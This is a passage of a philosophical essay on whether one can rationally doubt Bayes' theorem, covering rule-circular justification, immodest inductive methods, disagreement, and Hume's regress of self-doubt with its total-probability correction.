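Another objection concerns betting. Suppose someone gives a probability of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ to the denial of "if A then A". One of Yudkowsky's readers argued that a swindler could take her money by offering her a bet on that denial with a payoff more than 10¹⁰⁰ times the stake. Another reader replied that she needn't accept. Let p be the probability that her logic has failed so completely that she has no idea what would follow. In that case she has no reason to expect one action to turn out better than another, so the case contributes the same amount to the expected value of each. The difference in expected value between two actions is then

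(1 − p) × (the difference if her logic is sound)

As long as p is below 1, she prefers the same actions as she would if p were 0, so she can doubt logic a little without it affecting her decisions.

A third reader noted that this reply works for a total collapse of logic but not for ordinary mistakes. Suppose someone concludes in his head that 51 is prime, then learns that his reasoning contains an error. He can still use the fact that fewer than half of the numbers near 50 are prime, so he should turn down an even bet that 51 is. Most doubts about a theorem are more like this one, and they should affect what a person does.

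There are also cases in which a credence of 0 seems unavoidable. If a number is drawn uniformly at random from the real numbers between 0 and 1, each number has probability 0, yet one of them will come up. So a probability of 0 doesn't always mean that something is impossible. Many statisticians follow a compromise known as Cromwell's rule, which advises against prior probabilities of 0 or 1 except for statements that are logically true or false. This is sensible advice about physics and medicine, but it doesn't help the doubter, because it puts B among the exceptions, along with the rest of provable mathematics. She wants to know whether someone who makes mistakes in arithmetic is entitled to that exception. The calibration argument suggests that she isn't, even if an ideal agent would be.

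### What it means to suppose that B is false

In the proof-checker example, the doubter used P(valid|not B) = 0.05 as the probability that the checker returns "valid" if Bayes' theorem is false. For a coherent agent, P(not B) is 0, so this conditional probability is 0/0, which is undefined. The doubter also can't find the number by working out what would happen if B were false. "Not B" contradicts the axioms and ordinary arithmetic, and in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, including both that the checker returns "valid" and that it returns "invalid".

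Paul Gowder raised a similar problem in the 2008 discussion about the law of non-contradiction, which says that no statement is true together with its negation. Yudkowsky asked whether Gowder would walk away if every mathematician on Earth laughed at him and then offered to explain the truth over a couple of hours. Yudkowsky saw no harm in giving the law's negation a tiny credence and discarding any incoherent results of supposing it true. Gowder replied that one of those results, in any conventional logic, would be the law of non-contradiction itself. Yudkowsky answered that if he learned of a true contradiction, he would think it very likely that the correct logic was paraconsistent, meaning that contradictions don't entail everything. Gowder doubted that anyone could derive Bayes' rule from such a logic.

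Someone who doubts Bayes' theorem usually has a less exotic doubt in mind, perhaps that the usual proof contains an error. That is a claim about a piece of text, and she can suppose it true without seeing any contradiction. It is also the claim that checking the proof tests. But a flawed proof can have a true conclusion. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, Percy Heawood found a mistake in it in 1890, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976.

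Under this reading the numbers come out quite differently. Let 0.95 be her credence that the proof is sound, and let 0.99 and 0.05 be the chances that the checker passes a sound proof and a flawed one. After "invalid", her credence that the proof is sound is 1/6. Suppose she also thinks that 80% of well-established theorems would survive the discovery of a flaw in their usual proof. Her credence in B is then

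1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 0.8 ≈ 0.83

Before the verdict, her credence in the theorem was 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.99. A verdict of "invalid" therefore lowers it from 0.99 to 0.83, not from 0.95 to 0.17.

She may instead be unsure whether she has the right formula. Perhaps she has swapped two terms, and what she calls Bayes' theorem is P(H|E) = P(E|H)P(E)/P(H). That formula is false, and she can find this out. For a verdict of "valid", it gives a new credence of 0.99 × 0.943 / 0.95, or about 0.98, in B and 0.05 × 0.943 / 0.05, or about 0.94, in "not B". These add up to far more than 1, so the formula must be wrong, and she could get the correct answers from the table of 10,000 statements. In this case "B is false" means that the sentence she has in mind is false, and the real theorem isn't in doubt.

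The remaining possibility, which Gowder and Yudkowsky discussed, is that classical logic is wrong. Logicians have developed probability theories for several alternatives. Borja Macías, Coniglio and Hernández-Tello (2026) describe a number of these in *Paraconsistent and paracomplete probabilities* and add their own. Brian Weatherson's theory uses intuitionistic logic, in which "A or not A" is not always valid, so a person with little evidence either way can have low credence in each of A and "not A". Juliana Bueno-Soler and Walter Carnielli developed theories for paraconsistent logics, in which a contradiction can have a credence above 0.

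Some logics allow both. Imagine a computer that collects reports from several unreliable sources. Its information about A may support only A, only "not A", both, or neither. Suppose these four cases have probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. Then P(A) = 0.7, P(not A) = 0.5, and P(A and not A) = 0.3. The usual rule for adding probabilities has to allow for the overlap:

P(A or C) = P(A) + P(C) − P(A and C)

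So P(A or not A) = 0.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.9, and the missing 0.1 is the probability that the computer has no information about A.

Updating still works in such a theory. Borja Macías and colleagues restate Jeffrey's rule for a logic with six truth values, and Bayesian updating is the special case in which the evidence gets probability 1. If the computer learns A, it discards the cases that don't support A and rescales the remaining probability of 0.7 to 1. The new probability of "not A" is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, which classical logic would rule out but this one allows.

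Gowder's doubt is therefore mostly unfounded. The short form of Bayes' theorem holds even here, because "H and E" still has the same probability as "E and H", and we can still multiply and divide the probabilities as ordinary numbers. But the usual way of calculating P(E) fails. The doubter found P(valid) by adding the case in which B is true to the case in which it is false, which works only if exactly one of them holds. In a logic where both or neither might hold, she would need a different sum.

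Changing the logic is therefore not a good way to imagine B being false, because it alters the calculations around the theorem but the theorem still holds. Borja Macías and colleagues also don't treat mathematics as a likely place for true contradictions. Their logic has an operator that marks a statement as reliable, and the contradiction between a marked statement and its negation has probability 0 again. Their standard example is a mathematical conjecture. We may not know whether it is true, but we know that it is either true or false, and not both.

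The table of 10,000 statements gives a simpler account of the 0.05. Of the statements that looked as secure to the doubter as B does, 500 were false, and the checker passed 25 of them. She can know this about the checker's record without imagining a world in which Bayes' theorem fails. But if she starts deducing the consequences of "not B", she can eventually derive 0 = 1, along with every possible verdict of the checker. To keep the 0.05, she has to treat B as one more statement whose truth she can't yet see, and not reason from the supposition that it is false.

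## Whether a rule can support or undermine itself

Even when the doubter counts cases instead of using Bayes' theorem, she is still conditionalizing. If asked why anyone should conditionalize, she can point to how well it has worked, but she will conditionalize to decide how much that record counts for. The same difficulty affects every basic way of forming beliefs. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, the philosopher William Alston argued that people can justify trusting perception, memory or reasoning only with arguments that rely on those same sources.

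### Circular premises and circular rules

Much of the debate concerns modus ponens, the rule for inferring q from p and "if p then q". Boghossian (2001), in *Knowledge of Logic*, asks how people could justify this rule if it were their only basic rule of inference. They might appeal to the truth table for "if":

1. Suppose that p is true and that "if p then q" is true.
2. By the truth table, if p is true and "if p then q" is true, then q is true.
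3. Therefore, q is true.

The step to line 3 is an instance of modus ponens, so the argument is rule-circular. A rule-circular argument uses a rule to argue that the same rule is reliable, without listing that reliability as a premise. An argument that did list it would be premise-circular.

Boghossian finds two faults in premise-circular arguments. Anyone who gives one assumes what she was supposed to establish, and she could establish anything the same way, including that the moon is made of cheese. A rule-circular argument doesn't have the second fault to the same degree. The truth-table argument needs a suitable second line, which might not have been available, and it uses modus ponens once to reach a conclusion about every possible use of it.

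A rule-circular argument for modus ponens won't persuade anyone who doubts the rule, because they will reject the last step. Michael Dummett, who gave the classic defence of rule-circular arguments, replied that persuasion isn't always the aim. A philosopher with no real doubt about a rule may want to know why it is valid, and she can accept an explanation that uses it. Dogramaci (2010), in *Knowledge of Validity*, notes that advocates of these arguments recommend them to people for justifying their own belief that their rules are valid, not for use against sceptics.

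Boghossian accepts this use but doubts that logical laws have explanations of the kind Dummett had in mind. He holds that a person can have a genuine justification that would not persuade a determined sceptic. He thinks this is also true of our reasons for believing in other minds and the external world.

A complete ban on rule-circular arguments would be hard to accept. W. V. Quine hoped to justify logic empirically, by choosing whichever combination of scientific theory and logic best fits our observations. But someone comparing the combinations has to reason that the best one has a certain feature, that this one has it, and that this one is therefore the best. As Boghossian points out, making the comparison already requires the core of logic. If the ban means that nobody is entitled to use modus ponens, then nobody is entitled to the deductive argument for that conclusion either.

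### Bad rules that pass their own test

The trouble with allowing rule-circular arguments is that people with terrible rules can use them too. Counter-induction is the rule of expecting the opposite of what past experience suggests. Suppose a man has followed it for 1,000 days, predicting every evening that the sun would not rise the next morning, and has been wrong every time. When we tell him that his rule doesn't work, he replies that it has always failed so far, so it will probably succeed tomorrow. He has argued correctly by his own standards, just as other people do when they infer that induction will keep working because it has worked in the past.

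The counter-inductivist's confidence in his method depends on its past failures. If the sun stopped rising and his successes outnumbered his failures, he would have to predict that counter-induction would fail next time. But in a world like ours, where it keeps failing, he would never have to give it up.

Boghossian discusses a logical example, the rule that one may infer from any statement that all snow is white. A defender of the rule can assume that some statement P is true. By the rule, all snow is white. So if P is true, all snow is white. Since P could be any statement, the defender concludes that the rule never leads from a truth to a falsehood.

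Boghossian responds by restricting the permission to rules that help give words their meaning. Someone with no tendency to infer q from p and "if p then q" wouldn't mean by "if" what we mean by it, and so couldn't ask whether modus ponens is valid. He concludes that a thinker may use the rule before having any argument for it. The snow rule doesn't qualify, because nobody needs to infer "all snow is white" from arbitrary statements in order to understand it. He admits that philosophers still need an account of which rules give words their meaning. Schechter and Enoch (2006), in *Meaning and Justification*, grant that justification has to end somewhere and that basic rules are a plausible place for it to end, but they don't think this settles the matter.

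The restriction is more useful for defending B than for defending conditionalization. The proof of B uses logic and arithmetic, and at least the logic is the sort of thing Boghossian has in mind. It is much less clear that a person must conditionalize to understand any word. Someone who never moved towards P(H|E) on learning E arguably wouldn't have a conditional credence, but this would show only that she needs some rough tendency in that direction, and the medical student who ignores base rates may have that tendency.

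Another reply treats a rule-circular argument as a consistency check, which a rule can fail. For example, if most people believe that popular opinion is unreliable, anyone who follows the rule "believe whatever most people believe" has to conclude that she shouldn't follow it. The doubter's garbled version of Bayes' theorem failed a similar check when it gave her credences in B and "not B" that added up to far more than 1.

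Passing a check supports a rule more strongly when fewer unsound rules would also pass. Suppose the doubter has 100 candidate rules and thinks that 90 of them are sound. All the sound rules would pass a certain check, and so would half of the unsound ones. If she picks a rule at random and it passes, her credence that it is sound should rise only mildly, from 0.9 to 90/95, or about 0.95. If it fails, she can reject it, since every sound rule would pass. This calculation itself uses conditionalization, so a sceptic would not accept it.

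Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* is more relaxed about this circularity. He asks why he expects the sun to rise tomorrow. It has risen on thousands of days, but why should the future resemble the past? He could appeal to Occam's Razor, the principle of preferring the simplest theory that fits the facts, and say it has worked before. But that only helps if past success predicts future success.

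He doesn't think he should exempt any of these principles from questioning. But he can question them only with his present mind, which already relies on them. He should therefore use everything he knows, including what he knows about how brains go wrong, and change whatever turns out to be faulty. He accepts that a mind with the opposite assumptions would approve of those instead.

Boghossian lets people rely on certain rules before defending them, while Yudkowsky keeps every rule open to question as people go on using it. Yudkowsky's approach seems right for someone whose rules are already roughly sound, since she can use the better ones to correct the worse. But he offers no general test for telling good circular arguments from bad ones, and the man who expects the sun not to rise could follow the same advice without improving.

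### Immodest methods

Someone choosing among ways of learning from evidence will probably want the most accurate one, but she has to use one of them to estimate how accurate they all are. Lewis, in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), compares her to a shopper who finds several consumer magazines that rank consumer magazines, and has to know which one to read in order to find out which one to read. He calls a method immodest if someone who uses it will estimate that it is at least as accurate as any of its rivals.

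Lewis illustrates this with a family of methods devised by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Each method estimates the probability that the next marble from a bag is red by adding imaginary marbles to the sample, divided equally among the colours, and taking the proportion that are red. The more imaginary marbles a method adds, the more cautious it is.

Suppose the bag holds red and blue marbles, and 8 of the first 10 drawn were red. A bold method that adds no imaginary marbles gives the next one a probability of 0.8 of being red. A cautious method that adds 10, five of each colour, gives it 13/20, or 0.65. Let the error of a forecast q be (1 − q)² if the marble is red and q² if it is blue:

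| Method | Error if red | Error if blue | Expected error, for someone using the bold method | Expected error, for someone using the cautious method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold (0.8) | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Cautious (0.65) | 0.1225 | 0.4225 | 0.1825 | 0.2275 |

Someone who uses the bold method and someone who uses the cautious method each expect their own method to have the smaller error, so neither has a reason to switch.

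The result depends on how we measure error. If the error is the distance between the forecast and the truth, the bold forecast has an error of 0.2 if the marble is red and 0.8 if it is blue. A person using the cautious method would then expect an error of 0.65 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.41 from the bold method and 0.455 from her own, so she would rate the bold method higher. Lewis thought it plausible that large errors matter disproportionately, which is a reason to square errors.

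We can compare ways of updating in the same way. In the disease test, the agent's credence in H given a positive result is about 0.092. She expects a squared error of about 0.083 if she moves to 0.092 after a positive result and 0.25 if she moves to 0.5, so by her own credences conditionalizing is the better plan.

Lewis argued that immodesty is necessary for a good method but not sufficient. If a person trusts a method, wants accuracy and finds that the method favours a rival, she ought to switch, and she may have to switch again if the rival favours a third. Her trust can't settle until she reaches an immodest method. But immodesty is easy to achieve. Lewis borrowed the example of a fortune-teller who asks her crystal ball whether crystal gazing is reliable and sees the answer "Yes".

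Lewis also proved that, using Carnap's own measure of accuracy and evidence that fully describes a sample, exactly one method in the family is immodest. If the sample is all one colour, this is the boldest method, which would make a person certain after a single red marble that the next one would be red. Lewis took this as a reason to consider other methods or to measure accuracy differently, and preferred the second. His calculation had counted errors in situations that the evidence already ruled out. If we leave those out, every method in the family is immodest, so the test no longer helps anyone choose among them.

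### Rules that recommend their own replacement

On a conciliatory view of disagreement, if you learn that a friend whose judgment you respect has reached the opposite conclusion from the same evidence, you should move at least a little towards her opinion. If the friend rejects the conciliatory view, the same view implies that you should become less confident in it and more inclined to respond to disagreement as she does.

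In *How to Disagree about How to Disagree*, a chapter in Feldman and Warfield's collection *Disagreement*, Elga (2010) argues that this makes the view incoherent. Suppose *Consumer Reports* tells its readers to buy only toaster X, but also tells them to follow *Smart Shopper* instead, which recommends buying only toaster Y. A reader can't follow all of *Consumer Reports*' advice.

Elga applies the same reasoning to inductive methods, which specify what to believe after every possible course of experience. He adapts an argument by the philosopher Hartry Field. Suppose method M requires belief state X after lightning followed by a rainbow, and method N requires an incompatible state, Y. M also requires anyone who sees lightning to switch to N. A follower of M who sees lightning and then a rainbow can't do everything M requires, because M directly requires X but also requires her to follow N,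 which requires Y.

This applies only to a person's fundamental method. The rule "trust this forecaster until he has been wrong five days in a row" is coherent. A person who follows it stops trusting him after the fifth mistake, but she does so under a broader policy that she still accepts. Similarly, "follow M until you see lightning, then follow N" is a consistent policy, and someone who adopts it was never following M in full.

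Elga concludes that people should conciliate about most things but not about disagreement itself. He considers the objection that this exception is arbitrary, since disagreement is hardly easier or less controversial than other topics. He replies by returning to the example of *Consumer Reports*. Suppose the magazine has ranked itself first for 28 years running, and a reader complains that the editors don't apply their usual rigour to themselves. The editors can answer that when they recommend a toaster, they present the recommendation as a good one, so they can't consistently add that a magazine with contrary recommendations is better.

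That seems a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness, but it doesn't show that the magazine is any good. A fortune-teller could give the same answer, and so could people who never change their minds when others disagree. Elga's argument rules out a certain sort of method but doesn't settle which of the remaining ones to use.

Some defenders of conciliation reply that a person can doubt a norm and still follow it, so the conciliatory view might require her to lose confidence in conciliation while continuing to conciliate. This avoids the contradiction, but if her doubts grow, she could end up in the odd position of deferring to her friend about the weather because of a norm she thinks is probably mistaken.

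### Changing the basic rules

Field himself allows people to change their basic rules, although the argument that Elga adapted might seem to show that nobody could ever have a good reason to do so. He thinks basic rules are better or worse for particular goals, such as reaching true beliefs and avoiding false ones, rather than correct or incorrect in any straightforward sense. People have to use their present rules to find out how well those rules serve their goals, and they can revise the rules in light of what they find.

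This is compatible with Elga's argument if real people don't have a complete policy for every course of experience. Suppose someone always expects the future to match the frequencies she has seen. After drawing one red marble from a new bag, she is certain that the next will be red. She keeps a record over many bags and finds that when the first marble is red, the second is red only 70% of the time. Her forecasts of 1 had an average squared error of 0.3. If she had added one imaginary marble of each colour to her count, her forecast would have been 2/3 and her average squared error about 0.21.

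Her rule now gives her two answers about the next bag. The probability that the second marble is red is 1 if she extrapolates from the one marble she has drawn from it, and 0.7 if she extrapolates from her record. She has to choose between them, and she will presumably become more cautious about small samples. She has used her old habits to improve them, although they weren't a single consistent method before she made the choice.

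In *Rationality's Fixed Point*, Titelbaum argues that any mistake about what rationality requires is itself a failure of rationality. He restricts this claim to truths that people can know without relying on experience. For example, someone who misreads a requirement of rationality that Frank wrote on a napkin may have a false belief about what he wrote without being irrational.

Titelbaum argues from the premise that akrasia is irrational. Akrasia here means having an attitude that one believes rationality forbids. Suppose rationality requires a woman to believe that it will rain, but she thinks rationality forbids this belief. If she believes it will rain, she is akratic, and if she doesn't, she lacks a belief that rationality requires. To avoid both errors, she must correct her opinion about what rationality requires.

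Titelbaum infers that a person's total evidence can never support a false view about what rationality requires, and that when two equally capable people disagree, whoever assessed the evidence correctly should stand firm. In *Epistemic Modesty Defended* (2013), Christensen defends the contrary view that disagreement can oblige a person to revise a belief even if she was right the first time. Claire Field's *It's OK to Make Mistakes* (2017) opposes Titelbaum's thesis. She describes a conflict between three attractive claims, of which Titelbaum gives up the first: that people can be rationally mistaken about any subject, that akrasia is irrational, and that the requirements of rationality apply to everyone.

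Titelbaum evaluates a person's whole set of attitudes, not the person, so he isn't claiming that anyone who makes such a mistake deserves blame. He also connects the thesis to logical omniscience. Suppose someone has a credence of only 0.95 in "if all humans are mortal, then Socrates is mortal". She could then have a credence of 0.90 that all humans are mortal and 0.85 that Socrates is, although she should be at least as sure of the second as of the first. Titelbaum argues that theorists can't stop requiring certainty about logical truths without also giving up requirements on how a person's beliefs fit together.

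### If a trusted source says that Bayes' theorem is false

Suppose the respected mathematician now tells the doubter that B itself is false, and she considers him exactly as reliable as the proof checker. If she conditionalizes on his report, her credence in B falls from 0.95 to 1/6.

Boghossian's view allows her to check the proof herself. She may use modus ponens without first defending it, even if the mathematician rejects it too and she has no argument that would persuade him. But this permission covers only the logic, and doesn't settle how much she should trust him before she finishes checking.

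Following Yudkowsky, she would also use everything she knows about the mathematician, and ask how often he has been right about claims this surprising and whether he can produce a counterexample. She would keep reasoning as she does now until she found a specific fault.

On Lewis's view, she should ask what the alternative is. The mathematician has told her that the theorem is false, but he hasn't given her a more accurate method. If he offers her the version with P(H) and P(E) swapped, she can reject it without deciding whether to trust him. In the disease test, that version gives the probability of disease after a positive result as 0.9 × 0.0981 / 0.01, or about 8.8, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1.

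On Elga's view, her response should depend on what the mathematician disputes. If he disputes B, which is a mathematical statement, she can treat this as an ordinary disagreement and lower her credence in B, even to 1/6. If he repeats his claim the next day, she should not lower it again, because she already knew what he thought. But if he tells her to stop conditionalizing, and conditionalization is part of her fundamental method, she should not give it up just because he says so.

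Field would let her consider even that advice. She could record how accurate her predictions are when she conditionalizes and when she follows the mathematician's rule, and switch if his does better. At first she would have to judge the results by her present standards, but those standards could change too.

Titelbaum's position is the strictest. Since B is provable, a credence of 0.95 was already too low by the standard of logical omniscience, and the report can't make it rational for her to reject the requirements on credences that go with B. On this view, she should return to the proof and become certain. That is hard to do if she can't yet see whether the proof works, and Elga's advice seems more useful to her then. Titelbaum leaves open whether rationality requires certainty only about logical truths that are obvious or accessible enough to the person. But the proof of Bayes' theorem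 takes two lines, so that exception wouldn't cover someone who knows basic algebra for long.

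## Whether doubt about one's method destroys all confidence

The doubter allowed for mistakes by giving her calculation only 95% of the weight, but she might doubt that figure too, and then doubt her estimate of how doubtful it is. A participant in the 2010 discussion argued that doubts like these would eventually leave her with no confidence at all. Suppose we are 90% certain that an object is a "blegg", a made-up kind of thing, and then learn that the method we used goes wrong one time in ten. We are now only 90% certain that we should be 90% certain, which seems to make us 81% certain (0.9 × 0.9). If the method behind the 81% also goes wrong one time in ten, we are 72.9% certain. We have no obvious reason to stop there, and each repetition brings the figure closer to 0.

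Smaller doubts only delay this. With a doubt of one in a million, our confidence would take about 693,000 rounds to halve, but it would still shrink towards zero. The person who started the discussion was tempted to compare Bayesian updating to a religion, since it seemed to work only for people who never doubted it.

### Hume's version

David Hume made this argument much earlier, in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He began with mathematics. Its rules are infallible, but people make mistakes when they apply them, so even a proof gives us only a probability, which depends on how often our reasoning has failed before. A mathematician becomes more confident of a new proof each time he goes over it, and more so when his friends approve of it. Hume applied this to simple sums too. Nobody thinks the total of a long addition is certain,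 but it would be if each of the short additions that make it up were certain.

Hume then argued that we should correct any judgment of probability by considering how reliable our faculties are. But our estimate of their reliability is also only probable, which gives us a new doubt. Even if we settle that doubt in our own favour, we do so by another fallible judgment, and so on without end. He thought the original belief must eventually disappear, however strong it was and however small each new doubt, because "no finite object can subsist under a decrease repeated in infinitum".

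Hume didn't think anyone could accept this conclusion for long. He thought people go on believing things because the reasoning becomes strained after the first step or two and stops influencing them. He took this as evidence that belief is more a matter of feeling than of thought. The argument contains a mistake, though Hume's account implies that it is good and that people keep their beliefs because they are bad at following it.

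### The missing term

Imagine a machine that has labelled 1,000 objects as bleggs. Its sensor was working for 900 of them, and 90% of those, or 810, are bleggs. The sensor was broken for the other 100, but some of those may be bleggs too. If half of them are, the total is 810 + 50 = 860, and our confidence in any one label should be 0.86. It should be 0.81 only if none of the 100 are bleggs.

The general rule is the law of total probability:

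P(claim) = P(claim | method sound) × P(method sound) + P(claim | method unsound) × P(method unsound)

The doubter used the same kind of sum to find the probability that the checker would return "valid". The regress argument leaves out the second term, and this omission is correct only if the claim is certainly false whenever the method fails.

Leaving out the second term also makes a person's credences incoherent. If she is 90% sure that the object is a blegg, she is 10% sure that it isn't, and she reached both figures by the same method. Multiplying each by 0.9 gives 0.81 and 0.09, which add up to only 0.9. If she kept repeating this, both credences would approach 0, even though the object must either be a blegg or not be one. With the second term included, the credences are 0.86 and 0.14, which add up to 1.

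Now suppose that her confidence in the method itself comes from a second method, which she also doubts. The method is sound with probability 0.9 if the second method is sound and 0.5 if it isn't, and she is 90% sure of the second method. Her confidence in the first method is then 0.86, and her confidence in the claim is

0.9 × 0.86 + 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.844

She can add further levels of doubt in the same way:

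| Levels of doubt | By multiplication alone | By total probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.729 | 0.844 |
| 3 | 0.656 | 0.838 |
| 10 | 0.314 | 0.833 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.833 |

The right-hand column approaches 5/6. Hume was correct that each new doubt lowers her confidence, at least with these numbers. But each reduction is 0.4 times the one before (0.04, 0.016, 0.0064 and so on), and together they total only 1/15. Confidence can fall infinitely many times without approaching zero if the reductions shrink fast enough.

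To find the limit in general, let α be the probability of the claim if the method is sound and β its probability if the method is unsound, with α above β and both the same at every level. If P₁ is her confidence in the method, her confidence in the claim is

P₀ = αP₁ + β(1 − P₁) = β + (α − β)P₁

P₁ depends on the next level in the same way, so we can substitute β + (α − β)P₂ for it, and continue:

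P₀ = β + β(α − β) + β(α − β)² + …

As long as α − β is less than 1, this adds up to

β / (1 − α + β)

With α = 0.9 and β = 0.5, this is 0.5/0.6, or 5/6. If α is below 1, the limit is 0 only when β is 0.

Some claims do have a β of 0. For example, the doubter's claim "I made no mistake in my proof of Bayes' theorem" is false whenever she made a mistake, though B itself could still be true. Even so, her confidence in the claim about her proof would vanish only if β were also 0 at every later level. If β is 0 only at the first level and 0.5 after that, the limit is 0.9 × 5/6, or 0.75.

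The regress argument also fails in most cases for a simpler reason. P₀ is a weighted average of α and β, so it can't be lower than both. If the claim still has a probability of 0.5 when the method is unsound, no amount of doubt about the method can bring P₀ below 0.5.

### C. I. Lewis and Reichenbach

Several philosophers have left out the same term. *Fading Foundations* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg 2017) describes a dispute that began after C. I. Lewis (not David Lewis) published *Mind and the World Order* in 1929. C. I. Lewis wrote in 1946 that "if anything is to be probable, then something must be certain". He argued that a statement is probable only given some evidence, and that if this evidence is itself only probable, it needs further evidence. Unless the chain ends in something certain, he thought, the probability of the original statement is a product of infinitely many fractions, which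 he took to be 0.

Hans Reichenbach disagreed. He pictured knowledge as an elastic net of probabilities floating in open space, with no certainties to hold it up. When Bertrand Russell independently gave the same argument as C. I. Lewis in 1948, Reichenbach wrote to him that it left out the case in which the evidence is false, and Russell admitted the error within weeks. Lewis replied that even with the correction, Reichenbach would have to prove that an endless chain could give a probability other than 0, which he doubted was possible. Reichenbach died in 1953, apparently without supplying a proof.

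Atkinson and Peijnenburg give one, using the series above. Suppose a bacterium has a certain trait with probability 0.99 if its mother had it and 0.02 if she didn't. Even with β as small as 0.02, the probability that a bacterium has the trait settles at 0.02/0.03, or 2/3, over many generations. It doesn't fall to zero, as multiplication alone would suggest, because a few bacteria in each generation have the trait even though their mothers didn't.

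They also show that the far end of such a chain matters less as the chain grows, which they call "fading foundations". In the example with α = 0.9 and β = 0.5, each extra level multiplies the influence of the final level by 0.4. Ten levels down, changing the final method from certainly unsound to certainly sound changes the claim's probability by only about 0.0001. People who give up after a few levels of self-doubt may therefore lose very little accuracy, quite apart from the mental strain that Hume described.

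The result doesn't require α and β to be the same at every level, but it fails if α approaches 1 and β approaches 0 very quickly along the chain (roughly, faster than 1/n at the nth level). The influence of the far end then never fades completely, and the chain alone doesn't settle the probability of the claim. W. V. Quine noticed a related possibility in his 1946 lectures on Hume. Even if we wrongly leave out the second term, the product need not reach 0. If the successive doubts are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the products are 3/4, 2/3, 5/8 and so on, approaching 1/2. Hume could have replied that we have no reason to expect our doubts to shrink so quickly, so the missing second term is the more serious objection to him.

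Philosophers disagree about the wider importance of these results. *Infinite Epistemic Regress and Internalism* argues that Atkinson and Peijnenburg fail to address the traditional regress problem of how any belief can be justified if every reason needs another reason. *A Note Concerning Infinite Regresses of Deferred Justification* argues that the results are consistent with foundationalism, the view that all justification rests on beliefs that aren't justified by other beliefs. Both criticisms are reasonable, since the calculation takes every α and β as given, and a sceptic will ask where those values come from. Atkinson and Peijnenburg say they are not trying to answer the sceptic.

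The narrower argument that confidence must shrink to nothing still fails if the doubter is unsure about α and β. Suppose she knows only that α is between 0.85 and 0.95 and β is between 0.4 and 0.6. The limit increases with both, so it lies between 0.4/0.55, or about 0.73, and 0.6/0.65, or about 0.92. She is less sure what her confidence should be, but she has no reason to think it should be 0.

### Counting the same doubt twice

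In the 2010 discussion, someone else objected that people should update only on new information. If our 90% already allows for the chance that our method is faulty, we count that chance twice when we discount the 90% again. The original example is open to this objection. "Our method goes wrong one time in ten" might mean only that one in ten of the objects we call bleggs isn't one. If so, our 90% already accounts for those errors, and we should stay at 90%.

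Whether the objection applies depends on where the first number came from. Scott Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, distinguishes the probability that an argument or model gives to a conclusion from the confidence you should have once you consider that the argument may be wrong. He imagines an election model that gives the incumbent a greater than 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Suppose you think there is a 1% chance that the model is badly flawed, in which case the incumbent's chances are even. Your confidence that the incumbent will win should be about 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.995. You haven't counted anything twice, because the model's figure didn't include the chance that the model itself is flawed.

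*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies the same reasoning to disasters. If a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the probability given that the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. So doubt about a method can raise a probability, whereas Hume argued that it continually lowers it. Whether the probability rises or falls depends on whether the event is more or less likely if the method is unsound.

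Ord and colleagues point out that no argument can fully allow for the possibility that it is flawed, because that would take a further argument. This needn't revive the regress, because a person's credence doesn't have to be the output of a single argument. She can consider the argument, her record with similar ones and her general tendency to make mistakes, and form one overall judgment. If she is coherent, the law of total probability already holds for that judgment. For example, her credence of 0.9 might be the sum of 0.94 × 0.9, for the case in which her method is sound, and 0.54 × 0.1, for the case in which it isn't. Since the 0.9 already includes the second case, thinking about that case again gives her no reason to go lower.

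The same test applies at higher levels. In the table, she is right to go from 0.86 to 0.844 if she assumed that her way of assessing methods was sound when she set her confidence in the method at 90%. If the 90% was already her overall judgment, she should stop at 0.86. She should keep discounting forever only if every figure depended on a further method that she had not yet allowed for.

Real people often can't tell whether their credences already allow for their own mistakes, but their records can help. Suppose someone looks back at 1,000 claims she was 90% sure of. If 900 were true, her figure already allowed for mistakes from tiredness and misreading, since the record includes them. If only 860 were true, she should lower it. Similarly, if the doubter's 95% credence in B came from her record with familiar theorems, it already reflects how often she misjudges them. If it came only from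 checking the steps of one proof, she still has to allow for mistakes in her checking.

Confusing the two kinds of figure causes trouble in groups as well. *In defence of epistemic modesty* distinguishes a person's credence "by my lights" from her credence "all things considered", which also takes account of what her peers think. The first might be 0.8 and the second 0.6. If she told her peers only the 0.6 and they averaged it with their own opinions, they would count their own opinions twice.

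A second method can sometimes reduce the doubt. If two proofs each have a 10% chance of containing a flaw, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1%. Rechecking one proof helps less, because a person may miss the same error every time. Hume's mathematician therefore has good reason to value his friends' approval, provided they checked the proof themselves.

### Using probability to defend probability

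The correction relies on the probability calculus, so someone who doubts the whole calculus may not accept it. But doubting B alone isn't a good reason to reject the correction, because the machine's labels, like the proof checker's verdicts, required only counting cases.

A person who rejects the probability calculus can't use the regress argument either, because 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 is itself a calculation with probabilities. If she relies on multiplication to argue that her confidence should vanish, she also has to add the other term.

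Hume anticipated a reply of this sort and thought it too quick. He described the sceptic as an enemy of reason who uses reason's own authority against it. As the sceptic's arguments weaken reason, they lose their own authority to the same degree, until neither has any left. A sceptic can certainly argue this way. If the probability calculus implied that all confidence should fall to 0, its defenders would have a problem whether or not the sceptic believed in it. But the calculus doesn't imply this, and the sceptic got that result only by leaving out part of the sum.

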